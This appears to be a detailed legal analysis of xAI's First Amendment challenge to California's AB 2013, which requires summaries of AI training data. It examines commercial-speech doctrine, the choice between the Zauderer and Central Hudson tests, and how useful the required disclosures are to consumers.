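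The judge held only that xAI had "failed to carry its burden" of showing that it would probably prove the speech non-commercial. As a trial judge, he also had no power to depart from *Stolfi*, and xAI later told the Supreme Court that he had "felt bound" by it.

*Stolfi* doesn't completely settle the matter, though. The "actual or potential" phrase comes from *X Corp.*, where the panel described speech that communicates the *terms* of a transaction. Koh restated this as *information about* a transaction, and Judge Bernal quoted her version. The difference matters because training data is not a term of anyone's agreement with xAI. Koh's wording is considerably wider than the panel's, although it describes the earlier cases better, since guidelines on radio waves are not a term of a phone sale either.

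The *Stolfi* court also described Oregon's reports as "product-specific economic information". Training data is specific to a product, but little about it is economic except whether the developer bought or licensed it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replaced "economic" with an ellipsis when it applied the phrase to AB 2013 in its brief. The information may not need to be economic, because ingredient lists and phone warnings are not economic information either. Still, Sokhansanj and Arnold write that AI transparency laws face uncertainty because courts disagree about how far commercial speech extends when a disclosure is not closely tied to economic activity.

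Judge Bernal's reasoning is hardest to reconcile with a footnote in *X Corp.* The trial judge in that case had suggested that the reports were commercial because they were aimed at potential users and might affect their decision to join the platform. The Ninth Circuit rejected that test because it would let a state make a social media company disclose its managers' political affiliations, since a user worried about political slant might want to know them. Judge Bernal's main argument is close to the one the footnote rejects. He reasoned that the summaries help people decide which model to use, and he expressly included people worried about political bias.

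The conclusion is easier to defend if usefulness to consumers is only half of the test. The other half is Koh's requirement that the information have no independent expressive meaning, which distinguishes a manager's party membership from details about a dataset in a way that usefulness alone cannot. Party membership means something even to people who will never use the platform. The size of a dataset, or the period over which a developer collected it, means little except as a fact about how the developer made the product.

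### Is the test circular?

xAI says that the Ninth Circuit's test excludes nothing. In its Supreme Court brief the company called the reasoning "entirely circular". Any information that helps consumers make a decision about a transaction is, by that fact, information about the transaction. Any information about a transaction, in turn, improves the flow of commercial information. Since a disclosure that satisfies one part of the test will always satisfy the other, courts end up looking only at who is speaking. A company that makes products gets less protection than other speakers when it wants to stay silent, and xAI argued that the First Amendment forbids discrimination of that kind. PhRMA, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, likewise accused the Ninth Circuit of replacing the settled tests with a new one.

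The criticism is fair for those two parts, and Bea had made essentially the same point. But it overlooks the part about independent meaning, which is not circular, because the managers' political affiliations could help a consumer decide and would still fail that part. Koh denied that she had created a new test. She answered the complaint about limits by saying that Oregon's reports had a "close tether" to the sale of drugs, and that courts have to decide such cases on their facts. That answer gives a company little help in predicting the next case.

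### Handbags, watches and cars

xAI illustrated the lack of a limit with a series of disclosures that a state might demand next. Shoppers would like to know why Hermès and Rolex charge what they do, and how they choose who may buy a Birkin bag or a Daytona watch. Car buyers would change their minds if a manufacturer had to admit that it thought a competitor's SUV was better than its own. The brief also mentioned the electricity a clothing brand uses, the hours that junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs, and whether Apple's suppliers obey labour laws.

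Some of the examples are better than others. A law about Hermès's prices would be Oregon's law applied to handbags instead of drugs, so the *Stolfi* majority would probably call the required speech commercial. If that result seems wrong, the problem is how *Stolfi* treated explanations of prices, and AB 2013 does not require such explanations.

The car example asks for an opinion, as the law in *X Corp.* did, but Koh distinguished *X Corp.* because that law required political or ideological opinions. A view about SUVs is neither, so her reasoning doesn't clearly exclude the example from commercial speech. The example is a good objection to *Stolfi* but a weak one to AB 2013, which does not require xAI to compare Grok with anything.

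Bankers' hours and suppliers' labour practices are facts, but they belong to public arguments about work that go on whether or not anyone buys a phone. A court could exclude them from commercial speech because they have independent meaning. The electricity bill is harder to exclude because it is a fact about making a product, and some customers care about it. Like electricity, training data is something a company uses to make a product.

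Unlike electricity, which leaves no trace in a shirt, training data affects what a model can do. That is why the nonprofit's brief compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The brief adds that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued about trade secrets at the February hearing. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI mentioned its training data alongside Coca-Cola's secret formula. That comparison is of limited help to the company, because Coca-Cola lists its ingredients on the bottle and still keeps its formula secret.

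The ingredient comparison fits some of the twelve topics better than others. The sources and types of data affect how well a model will perform, but copyright status mostly doesn't. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that business buyers care about legal liability and that creative workers care whether developers pay artists for training data. The first is an ordinary commercial concern. The second is closer to xAI's question about whether Whole Foods buys its groceries sustainably. A buyer may well act on it, but it is an ethical judgment about the producer rather than about the quality of the product.

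California's argument on appeal closely follows Judge Bernal's. In the passage MLex quoted, the state said the summaries help people judge a model "relative to other options on the market". The state also called them "classic" commercial speech, which goes too far because the classic definition covers proposals to buy and sell. California wins only if commercial speech is a wider category than that.

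The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which works on free speech, argued for a wider category. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its amicus brief, the institute says courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products and services to circulate. It wants users to be able to make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". Informing consumers supports the judge's classification. Informing citizens may also be a good reason to want transparency, but that purpose makes the summaries sound more like contributions to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly.

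### Can a silent company be engaged in commercial speech?

xAI's complaint that Oregon's law applies even to a silent company is more basic, because it does not depend on where the limits are. If the company is saying nothing, xAI argued, there is no commercial speech to regulate, and the Ninth Circuit made a "category error" by applying a test for commercial speech. xAI quoted a 2003 decision of the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that courts had never applied the lenient standard for limits on commercial speech to speech that a law compels. The Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds.

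This objection applies to AB 2013 at least as strongly as to Oregon's law, because Oregon publishes the reports it collects, while California makes xAI do the publishing.

The argument probably fails under existing Ninth Circuit law. The phone retailers in Berkeley had not been advertising anything about radio waves when the city made them hand out its warning. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology gave other examples of companies that would prefer silence, such as drug makers that must disclose dangerous interactions, and argued that these disclosures are valuable precisely because no one would volunteer them. xAI could reply that a warning or label accompanies a sale, while a page on its website does not. But xAI is silent only about its data. It still offers Grok to the public, and that is why it must publish a summary. It would also be strange if California's case were weaker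 because it required a web page instead of a notice inside the chatbot, which would interfere more with what xAI wants to tell its users.

On appeal, xAI also argued that *Stolfi* applies only to reports that companies send to a government agency. The distinction is real and weakens California's reliance on the passage where Koh called the *Bolger* tests inapt, because she was writing about government reports. It matters much less for the rule that Judge Bernal applied, because Koh took that rule from cases in which landlords and phone shops had to give information directly to tenants and customers.

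### Which objections reach AB 2013?

The objection that a state is demanding a company's reasons applies mainly to Oregon. xAI has tried to extend it to California by focusing on two of the twelve topics, both of which require a kind of explanation: how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and the intended purpose of any cleaning. The nonprofit replied in its brief that there is no controversy about why developers clean data or what their systems are for. That is true when a developer removes duplicates or broken files, but less clearly true when it filters data to correct a political slant. A court troubled by this could object to those two topics without rejecting the other ten.

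Bea's dissent threatens the rest of the law more than its focus on pricing strategy suggests. He would have protected drug makers from having to disclose manufacturing costs. Although these are plain facts, he did not consider them commercial speech, because sellers do not normally mention such things when they propose a sale. AI developers do not normally tell customers how many data points they used, either. Yet Bea accepted that states can require product warnings, partly because warnings "describe the products being sold". A judge who followed him would have to decide whether a dataset is more like a manufacturing cost or a feature of the product. Judge Bernal's medical example supports treating it as a feature.

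AB 2013 also covers developers that sell nothing, including public agencies and groups that give their models away. It is harder to find even a potential commercial transaction in their case. Free use does not rule one out, since the *X Corp.* panel thought a social network's terms of service might be commercial speech. But a university laboratory that releases a model for other researchers is very different from a drug company or a phone shop. Judge Bernal did not have to consider such a developer because xAI, the plaintiff, competes for customers.

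## Why did he choose the middle test over the most lenient one?

Classifying the summaries as commercial speech ruled out strict scrutiny for the purposes of the motion, but left Judge Bernal with two possible tests. He chose Central Hudson, which is harder for California to meet, because the Supreme Court has seldom used Zauderer except against misleading advertisements. His reason is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit decisions that apply Zauderer where nobody has misled anyone. The choice also made California's win less secure, because the judge hinted that AB 2013 meets most of Zauderer's conditions.

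### The costs a lawyer left out

Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised in newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He offered to work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client wins, and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. That was true, but a client who lost might still have to pay court costs, which the advertisement didn't mention. Ohio disciplined him for the omission.

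In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld this part of the discipline. Most people don't know that lawyers treat "fees" and "costs" as different things, so a reader could easily conclude that losing would be free. The Court thought the risk so obvious that Ohio did not need a survey to prove it.

The Court reviewed the requirement leniently for two reasons. The narrow reason is that a state may ban misleading advertisements altogether, so making the advertiser add a fact is a milder step. The broad reason is that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so a seller has little constitutional interest in keeping facts from them.

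In its Supreme Court brief in the Oregon case, xAI said an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding information "necessary to avoid misleading consumers". But the Court described the lawyer's interest in "not providing any particular factual information in his advertising" as minimal, without limiting this to information needed to avoid misleading consumers. The Court's reference to advertising does help xAI, though in a different way.

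If Zauderer rests on the narrow reason, it does not apply to AB 2013, because California has not accused xAI of misleading anyone about its data. If the broad reason is enough, the test should cover any plain fact that helps people choose a product.

Another part of the same opinion favours the broad reading. Ohio had also disciplined Zauderer for printing a drawing of the device and for soliciting clients with a particular legal problem. The Court reviewed those two restrictions on his speech under Central Hudson, the harder test, and rejected both. It used the easier test for what Ohio made him add.

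### Two differences between two cases

The judge relied mainly on *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). The case concerned a federal law that required firms advertising bankruptcy help to say that they are debt relief agencies and that they help people file for bankruptcy. Congress was worried about advertisements that promised to erase debts without mentioning bankruptcy, which has its own costs. A law firm challenged the requirement and argued for intermediate scrutiny, but the Supreme Court applied Zauderer and upheld the law.

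To do that, the Court had to explain *In re R.M.J.* (1982), an earlier decision that applied Central Hudson to lawyers' advertising. Missouri had disciplined a lawyer partly for describing his practice in words that were not on an approved list, such as "personal injury" instead of "tort law". Nobody had shown that the words misled clients.

Judge Bernal read this explanation to mean that Central Hudson applies when the advertising is not misleading. In the passage The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, he reasoned that AB 2013 is "even further afield" from Zauderer's original setting. He has a point, because AB 2013 isn't limited to advertisements, let alone deceptive ones, and training data isn't a term of xAI's service in the way that court costs were a term of Zauderer's.

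But the Missouri and bankruptcy cases differ in two ways, and the judge used only one of them. Missouri restricted what a lawyer could say in advertisements that weren't misleading, while Congress required law firms to add disclosures to advertisements that were. AB 2013 requires disclosure, like the bankruptcy law, but there is no deception to correct, as in the Missouri case. Neither case involved that combination, so *Milavetz* doesn't determine which test applies to AB 2013.

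The judge's wording suggests he considered the question close. He said he "might be inclined" to find that the speech AB 2013 requires is purely factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. He wrote only that the Supreme Court's limited use of Zauderer "counsels against" relying on it here, and that Central Hudson "would appear to be more on-point". He did not hold that Zauderer can never apply when there is no deception.

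### Phones, soft drinks and meat

The Ninth Circuit has decided that it can. In *CTIA – The Wireless Association v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a trade association for phone companies challenged a Berkeley rule that required phone shops to notify customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-wave radiation than federal guidelines allow.

Although no shop had misled anyone, the court applied Zauderer and refused to block the notice. In passages that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes, the court said it was "squarely" addressing whether the test applies when a city is not trying to prevent deception. It held that preventing deception "is not the only governmental interest" that can support a required commercial disclosure. The city needed a substantial interest, which here means one that is "more than trivial".

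Earlier that year, an enlarged panel of the same court had said much the same in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco*, a case about health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote separately to object to using the lenient test where no speech was false or misleading. Her position, which is close to the one Judge Bernal found persuasive, did not win a majority.

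A trial judge in California has to follow these decisions unless the Supreme Court has since undermined them. *Milavetz* could not have undermined them because it was decided nine years earlier. The Volokh Conspiracy's extract on the choice of test does not discuss either case.

Judge Bernal had a more recent model in *Stolfi*, where the Ninth Circuit applied Central Hudson to Oregon's drug-price law. According to xAI's brief, the panel did not dispute that Zauderer was inapplicable to a law unrelated to misleading advertisements. *Stolfi* explains why a trial judge might apply Central Hudson, but it is weak authority against Zauderer, because a court that upholds a law under the harder test doesn't need to decide whether an easier one was available. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe this as a common shortcut. Judge Bernal could only partly use it, because he never found that AB 2013 passes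 Central Hudson, only that xAI had not shown it would probably fail.

Other appeals courts have also applied Zauderer in cases that didn't involve deception. In 2014 the full D.C. Circuit applied it to country-of-origin labels on meat. Those labels are probably a better comparison for AB 2013 than Berkeley's radiation notice, because they show where a product came from and don't warn of any danger.

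Both amicus briefs for California ask the Ninth Circuit to use a lenient test. The Knight Institute says that, under the relaxed standard it favours, xAI has not shown a violation because the law advances the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, relies on *CTIA* and *American Beverage*. Its argument is convincing as an account of Ninth Circuit law, but it is less certain that the Supreme Court would agree. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the view that *Zauderer* covers only deception a minority position that could still gain ground.

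### xAI's case against both lenient tests

xAI's position is more radical than Judge Bernal's. Its objection that a silent company is not engaged in commercial speech would rule out both lenient tests. Central Hudson would cover only restrictions on what a company has chosen to say, and Zauderer only the facts a state adds to stop such speech misleading people.

xAI pointed out that the Supreme Court has never applied Zauderer outside misleading advertising. The company cited *United States v. United Foods* (2001), in which a mushroom grower objected to paying for the industry's generic advertisements. The Court declined to rely on Zauderer there, partly because the payments were not needed to make the grower's own advertising truthful. The case is of limited help to xAI because paying for a message that one's mushrooms are no better than anyone else's is quite different from reporting facts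 about one's own product.

xAI also quoted a 2015 decision of the D.C. Circuit, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, for the proposition that the Supreme Court "emphatically" confined the test to misleading advertising. The D.C. Circuit's sentence actually refers to advertising, without the word "misleading". The panel could hardly have written otherwise, because the full court had decided the meat case the year before. Still, this narrower limit could help xAI. A court could hold that Zauderer stops at advertising and the point of sale, and a training-data summary belongs to neither.

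Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answered that the Supreme Court has already looked beyond misleading advertising. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the justices discussed laws that made social media platforms explain their decisions to remove users' posts. They said the lower courts should ask whether the disclosures "unduly burden expression", and cited *Zauderer*. But the Court sent the cases back without upholding the requirements or examining which test should govern them. *Moody* suggests that the justices don't regard deception as essential, but they didn't rule on that question.

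California has a better argument in *NIFLA*, the case about crisis pregnancy centres. In a footnote to its brief, xAI accepted that *Zauderer* may also cover "health and safety warnings", because states have required them for so long. This concession would let xAI explain away the Berkeley case, *CTIA*, without helping California, since AB 2013, as xAI noted in its motion, does not make developers warn the public about dangers. But xAI quoted only part of the sentence in *NIFLA*. In the rest of it, the Court said it was also not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". That describes most of what AB 2013 requires, and the Ninth Circuit relied on *NIFLA* in *CTIA* when it rejected the deception limit.

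### Twelve answers about one model

Whether AB 2013 would meet Zauderer's conditions depends on what developers have to write. Suppose a small company sells veterinary practices a chatbot it trained on journal articles, posts from a pet owners' forum and notes from clinics. The company's summary might contain the answers below.

| Topic | The company's answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Two journal publishers, one public forum and 40 clinics | Fact |
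| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | The articles supply medical knowledge, and the notes show how vets write | Explanation |
| 3. Number of data points | 10 to 20 million documents | Fact, as an estimate |
| 4. Types of data points | Articles, forum posts and clinical notes | Fact |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent | Yes, copyright covers the articles and probably most of the posts | Fact, with some legal judgement |
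| 6. Purchase or licence | The company licensed the articles but not the posts | Fact |
| 7. Personal information | Yes, some notes name pet owners | Fact, under a legal definition |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | No | Fact, under a legal definition |
| 9. Cleaning and its purpose | Removal of duplicates, and of home remedies that the company's vets thought unsafe | Fact, then explanation |
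| 10. Period of collection | January 2019 to the present, and continuing | Fact |
| 11. Dates of first use | May 2025 | Fact |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes, 5,000 invented case histories | Fact |

Ten of the twelve disclosures are easy to call factual. In *CTIA* the Ninth Circuit asked whether a required statement is "literally true", with an exception for true statements that mislead. Dates, licences and quantities easily meet that test. The exception should seldom matter, because the company chooses its own words and can add context. If it worries that "40 clinics" sounds like too few, it can explain that the clinics are large.

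Answering the copyright question takes more judgment, because someone has to decide whether something like a short forum post is original enough for copyright to protect it. In practice, though, the company only has to say whether the datasets contain any protected material, and almost any large collection of recent text does.

The second topic is harder to classify, and no one can fully settle whether it is purely factual until California says how much detail it requires. In its motion, xAI asked whether a developer must reveal its "internal strategies" for valuing individual datasets or may just say that the data makes the model more effective. The vets' chatbot company could write the one-line answer in the table without revealing its plans, but a ranking of its datasets by commercial importance would be closer to the pricing strategy that Judge Bea wanted to protect in *Stolfi*.

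In the ninth topic, what the company removed is a fact, but its reason for removing it involves a judgement about which remedies are unsafe. Some pet owners would disagree with that judgement. The company doesn't have to persuade them, though, because it is only reporting what it was trying to do, and that report can be true or false.

Some precedent supports treating reasons this way. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied Zauderer to a securities rule that made companies disclose why they were buying back their own shares, and rejected the First Amendment challenge. It later vacated the rule on unrelated grounds. In *X Corp.*, however, the Ninth Circuit treated a platform's reasons for its moderation policies as different in kind from the policies themselves. The veterinary company looks more like the firms buying back shares than the platform.

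The legislature seems to have been inconsistent about explanations. Under the statute, a developer "may" describe why it needed synthetic data but must explain the purpose of any data cleaning. If the legislature had made both explanations optional, the law would be easier to defend under Zauderer.

A separate problem is that the list is "not limited to" its twelve topics. The summary might therefore have to include something else, and nobody can say whether an unnamed disclosure is purely factual. A court could address this by reading "not limited to" narrowly.

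### Factual but controversial?

Zauderer also requires the information to be uncontroversial, a condition the Supreme Court made more important in *NIFLA*. The notice in the pregnancy centres was accurate, but the Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice concerned other people's services and abortion, one of the most divisive subjects in the country.

According to Sokhansanj, xAI's complaint drew on this line of cases, treating the law's alleged concern with bias as a politically controversial subject. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that by the time of the appeal, xAI had dropped its arguments that the disclosures were non-factual or controversial.

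xAI has a stronger argument on copyright. Writers and publishers are suing AI companies over training data, and Loring noted that plaintiffs might use the summaries to obtain information they have been fighting to get in court. But an answer can be damaging without being controversial in the relevant sense. In *CTIA* the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a factual statement as controversial merely because someone could connect it with a controversial issue. The veterinary company can acknowledge that the forum posts are under copyright and still maintain that it had the right to use them.

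Governments have had more trouble defending disclosures when scientists disagree. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to California's cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller. The Ninth Circuit found these warnings too controversial for Zauderer because scientists disputed the risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be informally separating disclosures that imply a product is harmful from those that tell users how it works. AB 2013 mostly belongs in the second group, because it doesn't require developers to repeat a conclusion reached by the state, such as California's conclusion that glyphosate causes cancer.

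### Who asked for Zauderer?

Judge Bernal wrote in the order that "Plaintiff contends" that Zauderer provides the appropriate standard. This is puzzling because the plaintiff, xAI, wanted strict scrutiny and had no obvious reason to ask for the test most favourable to California.

xAI's opening motion doesn't cite *Zauderer* at all. It asks for strict scrutiny and then argues that the law fails under "whatever form of heightened scrutiny applies". It does cite *CTIA*, but only for the point that irreparable harm is relatively easy to show in a First Amendment case. Sokhansanj reports that the complaint did discuss Zauderer, in order to argue that courts should confine it to deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a transaction.

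xAI may have made a fallback argument later in the briefing. It could have said that if the summaries are commercial speech, Zauderer is the only test for a required disclosure, and AB 2013 fails it because there is no deception to correct. That would fit its later argument to the Supreme Court about Central Hudson and restrictions. Alternatively, the judge may have written "Plaintiff" where he meant "Defendant". California's opposition, as quoted by MLex, stressed that the disclosures are factual, which sounds rather like Zauderer. But PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the state asked for Central Hudson. It remains unclear which explanation is right.

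The sentence may also explain why PPC Land wrongly calls Zauderer the "stricter" test that xAI had urged. A reader told that the plaintiff wanted Zauderer and the judge chose another test could reasonably assume that the plaintiff wanted the stricter one.

Loring made a different error in writing that Judge Bernal "applied the Zauderer framework". The judge considered that test and declined to use it. Loring then said that the disclosures were subject to intermediate scrutiny, which is the Central Hudson standard, so the article mixes the two tests. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology made a similar error in a footnote that referred to the "Zauderer framework on which the district court relied". The rest of its brief makes clear that it wants the appeals court to apply Zauderer.

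### What California would have to prove

The choice matters most for arguments about whether California could have chosen a better method. In Zauderer (1985), the Supreme Court refused to reject a disclosure rule merely because someone could imagine another way to achieve the state's purpose, or because the rule left part of the problem untouched. Under that test, California would need to show that the summaries were reasonably connected to informing consumers, but not that it had picked the best method.

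Several of xAI's objections would carry much less weight under the most lenient test. The company says that consumers learn more from tests of a model's performance, such as the "model cards" it publishes, than from a description of the data. It also objects to disclosures about old models that few people use. A judge applying Central Hudson must decide whether the law is more extensive than necessary, and so has to take both objections seriously. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe more generally that, even if some disclosure is permissible, Central Hudson gives courts more room to find that the legislature demanded too much.

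Even a factual disclosure requirement fails under Zauderer if it is unjustified or unduly burdensome, and the state has to prove that it is neither. San Francisco lost the soft drinks case on this point, because its warning had to fill at least 20 per cent of each advertisement and the city had not shown that the warning needed so much space.

xAI would struggle to make a similar argument, since its summary takes no space from an advertisement. The company says that locating and cataloguing old datasets would take substantial time and money, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues, citing *NIFLA*, that this part of the test is about burdens that discourage protected speech. On that reading, neither the cost of paperwork nor the loss of a trade secret counts for much, and xAI would have to rely on its takings claim to protect its secrets.

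The choice of test made no difference to the March motion, but it could well decide the case. xAI could not show that it would probably win under Central Hudson, which is harder for the state to meet, so it could not have done so under Zauderer. In the glyphosate litigation, the Ninth Circuit ruled out Zauderer and applied Central Hudson, and California's warning failed. With AB 2013, the judge was already inclined to think that the law met Zauderer's conditions on content and burden. He also thought it strained credulity to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Under Zauderer, xAI would have had little left of its speech claim unless it could persuade a higher court to narrow the test.

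By July 2026, according to Transformer, California was asking for the more lenient standard too, even though it had won under Central Hudson. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the publication that these challenges are expensive, and that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". His concern applies even to laws that courts eventually uphold. Under Central Hudson, a developer can demand evidence about how consumers use a disclosure and whether a shorter one would serve them as well, and a state may need years of litigation to produce that evidence.

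## Did the judge find that the law serves consumers well enough to stand?

Judge Bernal held only that xAI had not shown that AB 2013 would probably fail the Central Hudson test. He found it hard to believe that training-data summaries are useless to consumers, but he left open whether they are useful enough to justify the law and whether California demanded more than it needed.

### A ban on advertising electricity

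The test takes its name from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission of New York* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity. It kept the ban after the shortage ended, and a utility sued. The Supreme Court asked four questions:

1. Does the speech concern something lawful, and is it free of deception?
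2. Does the state have a substantial interest?
3. Does the regulation directly advance that interest?
4. Is the regulation no more extensive than necessary?

New York lost on the last requirement. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that advertising raises demand, since the utility was unlikely to have fought the ban otherwise. But the ban also covered advertisements for devices that save energy, such as heat pumps, and the regulator had not shown that a narrower rule would fail. New York also argued that the ban kept electricity rates fair, but the Court thought the link between advertising and fair rates was too speculative to count as direct.

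Later decisions both loosened and tightened the test. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court required only a reasonable fit between a law and its purpose, so a state need not choose the least restrictive method available. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), which concerned Florida's ban on accountants soliciting clients in person, the Court required evidence that the harm was real and that the ban would reduce it to a material degree. It also said that judges may not replace the interests a state puts forward with better ones of their own.

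Those cases were about restrictions on speech. For a disclosure law, direct advancement depends on how much the information helps people, and fit depends on whether the state could have helped them about as much by requiring less disclosure.

### More than curiosity

The government cannot make a company disclose information just because people want to know it. The best-known example is *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), in which the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Vermont did not claim that the milk was unsafe, but relied on consumers' strong interest in knowing. The court held that curiosity alone could not justify compelling even an accurate statement.

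Judge Bernal accepted the principle. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy published, he wrote that consumer curiosity alone is "generally insufficient". He added that the litigation "may reveal" that California's interests are "not limited to transparency for its own sake", so California still has to prove that they go further.

The state already had some material to show how the law could help consumers. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, said that consumers could use the information to "compare competing systems and services", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In a fuller version of her explanation, quoted in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's brief for the appeal, Irwin said that consumers could also decide how much confidence to place in a system and take precautions against its shortcomings. For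 example, a company that knew a model had seen few legal documents could have a lawyer check its contracts.

*Stolfi* helps California. According to the nonprofit's brief, the Ninth Circuit recognised a substantial interest in narrowing severe gaps between what buyers and suppliers know, so that buyers can make informed decisions and the market works more efficiently. AI has a similar gap, because developers know what went into their models and customers can't find out by inspecting them. The brief cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that compares developers' disclosures. The index found that companies are least open about what goes into building a model, including its training data.

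The comparison with Vermont also favours California, at least for most of the twelve topics. Federal regulators had found no significant difference between the two kinds of milk, whereas training data changes what a model can do. An exception is the date a developer first used a dataset, which is closer to a matter of curiosity.

In the legislative history, committee staff also mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), privacy, copyright and images of child sexual abuse in training data. The nonprofit builds on these interests and adds public health. To show the stakes for children, it cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse, an increase of 26,362 per cent over 2024. No one disputes that preventing such abuse is a substantial interest, but it is hard to connect to a high-level summary, which would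 help only if a developer named a dataset with a known problem.

Because of *Edenfield*, it also matters which interests California itself defends. In its appeal brief, the state claimed "an important governmental interest" in providing transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Alone, that claim sounds rather like a defense of transparency for its own sake. But Popular AI reports that the state also said the summaries help people compare systems and assess where their biases or limitations might come from. That argument is safer because it is close to the one that succeeded in *Stolfi*.

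### Useless to whom?

In its motion, xAI argued that consumers could not use the summaries. It said they care about how well a model performs, and most lack the expertise to tell from the sources or sizes of datasets whether one model is better than another. Because competitors have that expertise and a motive to use it, xAI argued, AB 2013 mainly helps them.

The judge answered that it "strains credulity" to suggest that "no consumer is capable of making a useful evaluation" from information about datasets. In its motion, xAI had made the weaker claim that a list of raw datasets gives "the average consumer" no meaningful information. Someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes may well learn nothing from a training-data summary, even if a hospital's purchasing department learns a good deal. The judge's answer rebuts the claim that no consumer benefits, but it does not establish that the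 law helps consumers to a material degree, as *Edenfield* requires.

Still, considering only the average user can understate how useful a law is. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes several professional buyers who need to know about training data. A financial adviser may have to find out whether a system has taken in confidential information that could affect share prices. Businesses in regulated industries may be liable if a system infringes copyright or breaks privacy law. Ordinary users can also benefit indirectly, because journalists and researchers can read the summaries and explain them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, says on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that journalists and researchers already use transparency reports to assess the risks of AI.

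One of the nonprofit's examples is that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have promised some customers that they will cover copyright claims arising from their AI products. These promises suggest that business buyers do worry about what went into a model, but also that a contract can deal with part of that worry without public disclosure.

xAI's evidence on this question was thin. Its motion relied on a sworn declaration from an employee whom it calls only Stanley, and for the claim that consumers cannot judge a model from its datasets it cited a single paragraph. It cited no survey of users and no experiment. Stanley may be right about most customers, but a court would want more than the word of someone who works for the company that wants to keep the information secret.

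The nonprofit's evidence is mostly indirect. It cites an April 2026 paper by Alexander Erlei and colleagues on how hidden differences in quality affect markets for AI. The paper's title refers to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer less for every car and owners of good cars stop selling. Erlei and colleagues write that "large information gaps remain" in AI despite regulators' efforts. This supports the state's claim that there is a problem, but it doesn't show that AB 2013's summaries reduce it.

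### Test results or training data?

xAI would rather have customers judge its models by their results. It publishes model cards, which are short reports on how a model performed in tests. The one for Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025, covers political bias and how the model responds when someone asks it to give a wrong answer. For someone who only wants to know how good a model is, such reports, or the tests by outside certifiers that xAI's motion also mentioned, are probably more useful than information about data.

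But test results can mislead a reader who doesn't know what the model trained on. If a test's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may be repeating answers instead of working them out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. CAIDP, several AI researchers and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence raised it in an amicus brief, among other problems that they wrote "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", as quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

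Some of the listed problems have little to do with performance. A model can pass every test even if it was trained on people's private messages or on books its developer had no right to copy. Model cards also can't replace a legal duty, because each company chooses which tests to report.

The researchers make a good case for disclosing training data in general, but under Central Hudson, California has to defend the specific disclosures AB 2013 requires. The table compares the problems the researchers list with the law's twelve topics.

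| Problem | Closest topic | What a short answer would tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 7 | Whether there is any, but not how much or whose |
| Benchmark contamination | None, unless the sources under topic 1 are very specific | Usually nothing |
| Copyrighted material | 5 and 6 | Whether there is any, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
| Illegal material | 1, if the developer names its datasets | Whether it used a dataset with a known problem |
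| Representational bias (data that covers some groups poorly) | 4 | What types of data there are, but probably not whom they describe |
| Synthetic feedback loops (models learning from other models' mistakes) | 12 | Whether the developer used synthetic data, but not how much |
| Domain mismatch (data that does not suit the task) | 1 and 4 | Whether the data covers the reader's field, if the answer is specific enough |

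The law is most useful on copyright and domain mismatch, and Judge Bernal's example of medical data is a case of domain mismatch. It is least useful on benchmark contamination, even though that is the researchers' best answer to xAI's argument about model cards. A developer that names "the public internet" as a source has probably trained on many published tests, but no reader could tell which ones.

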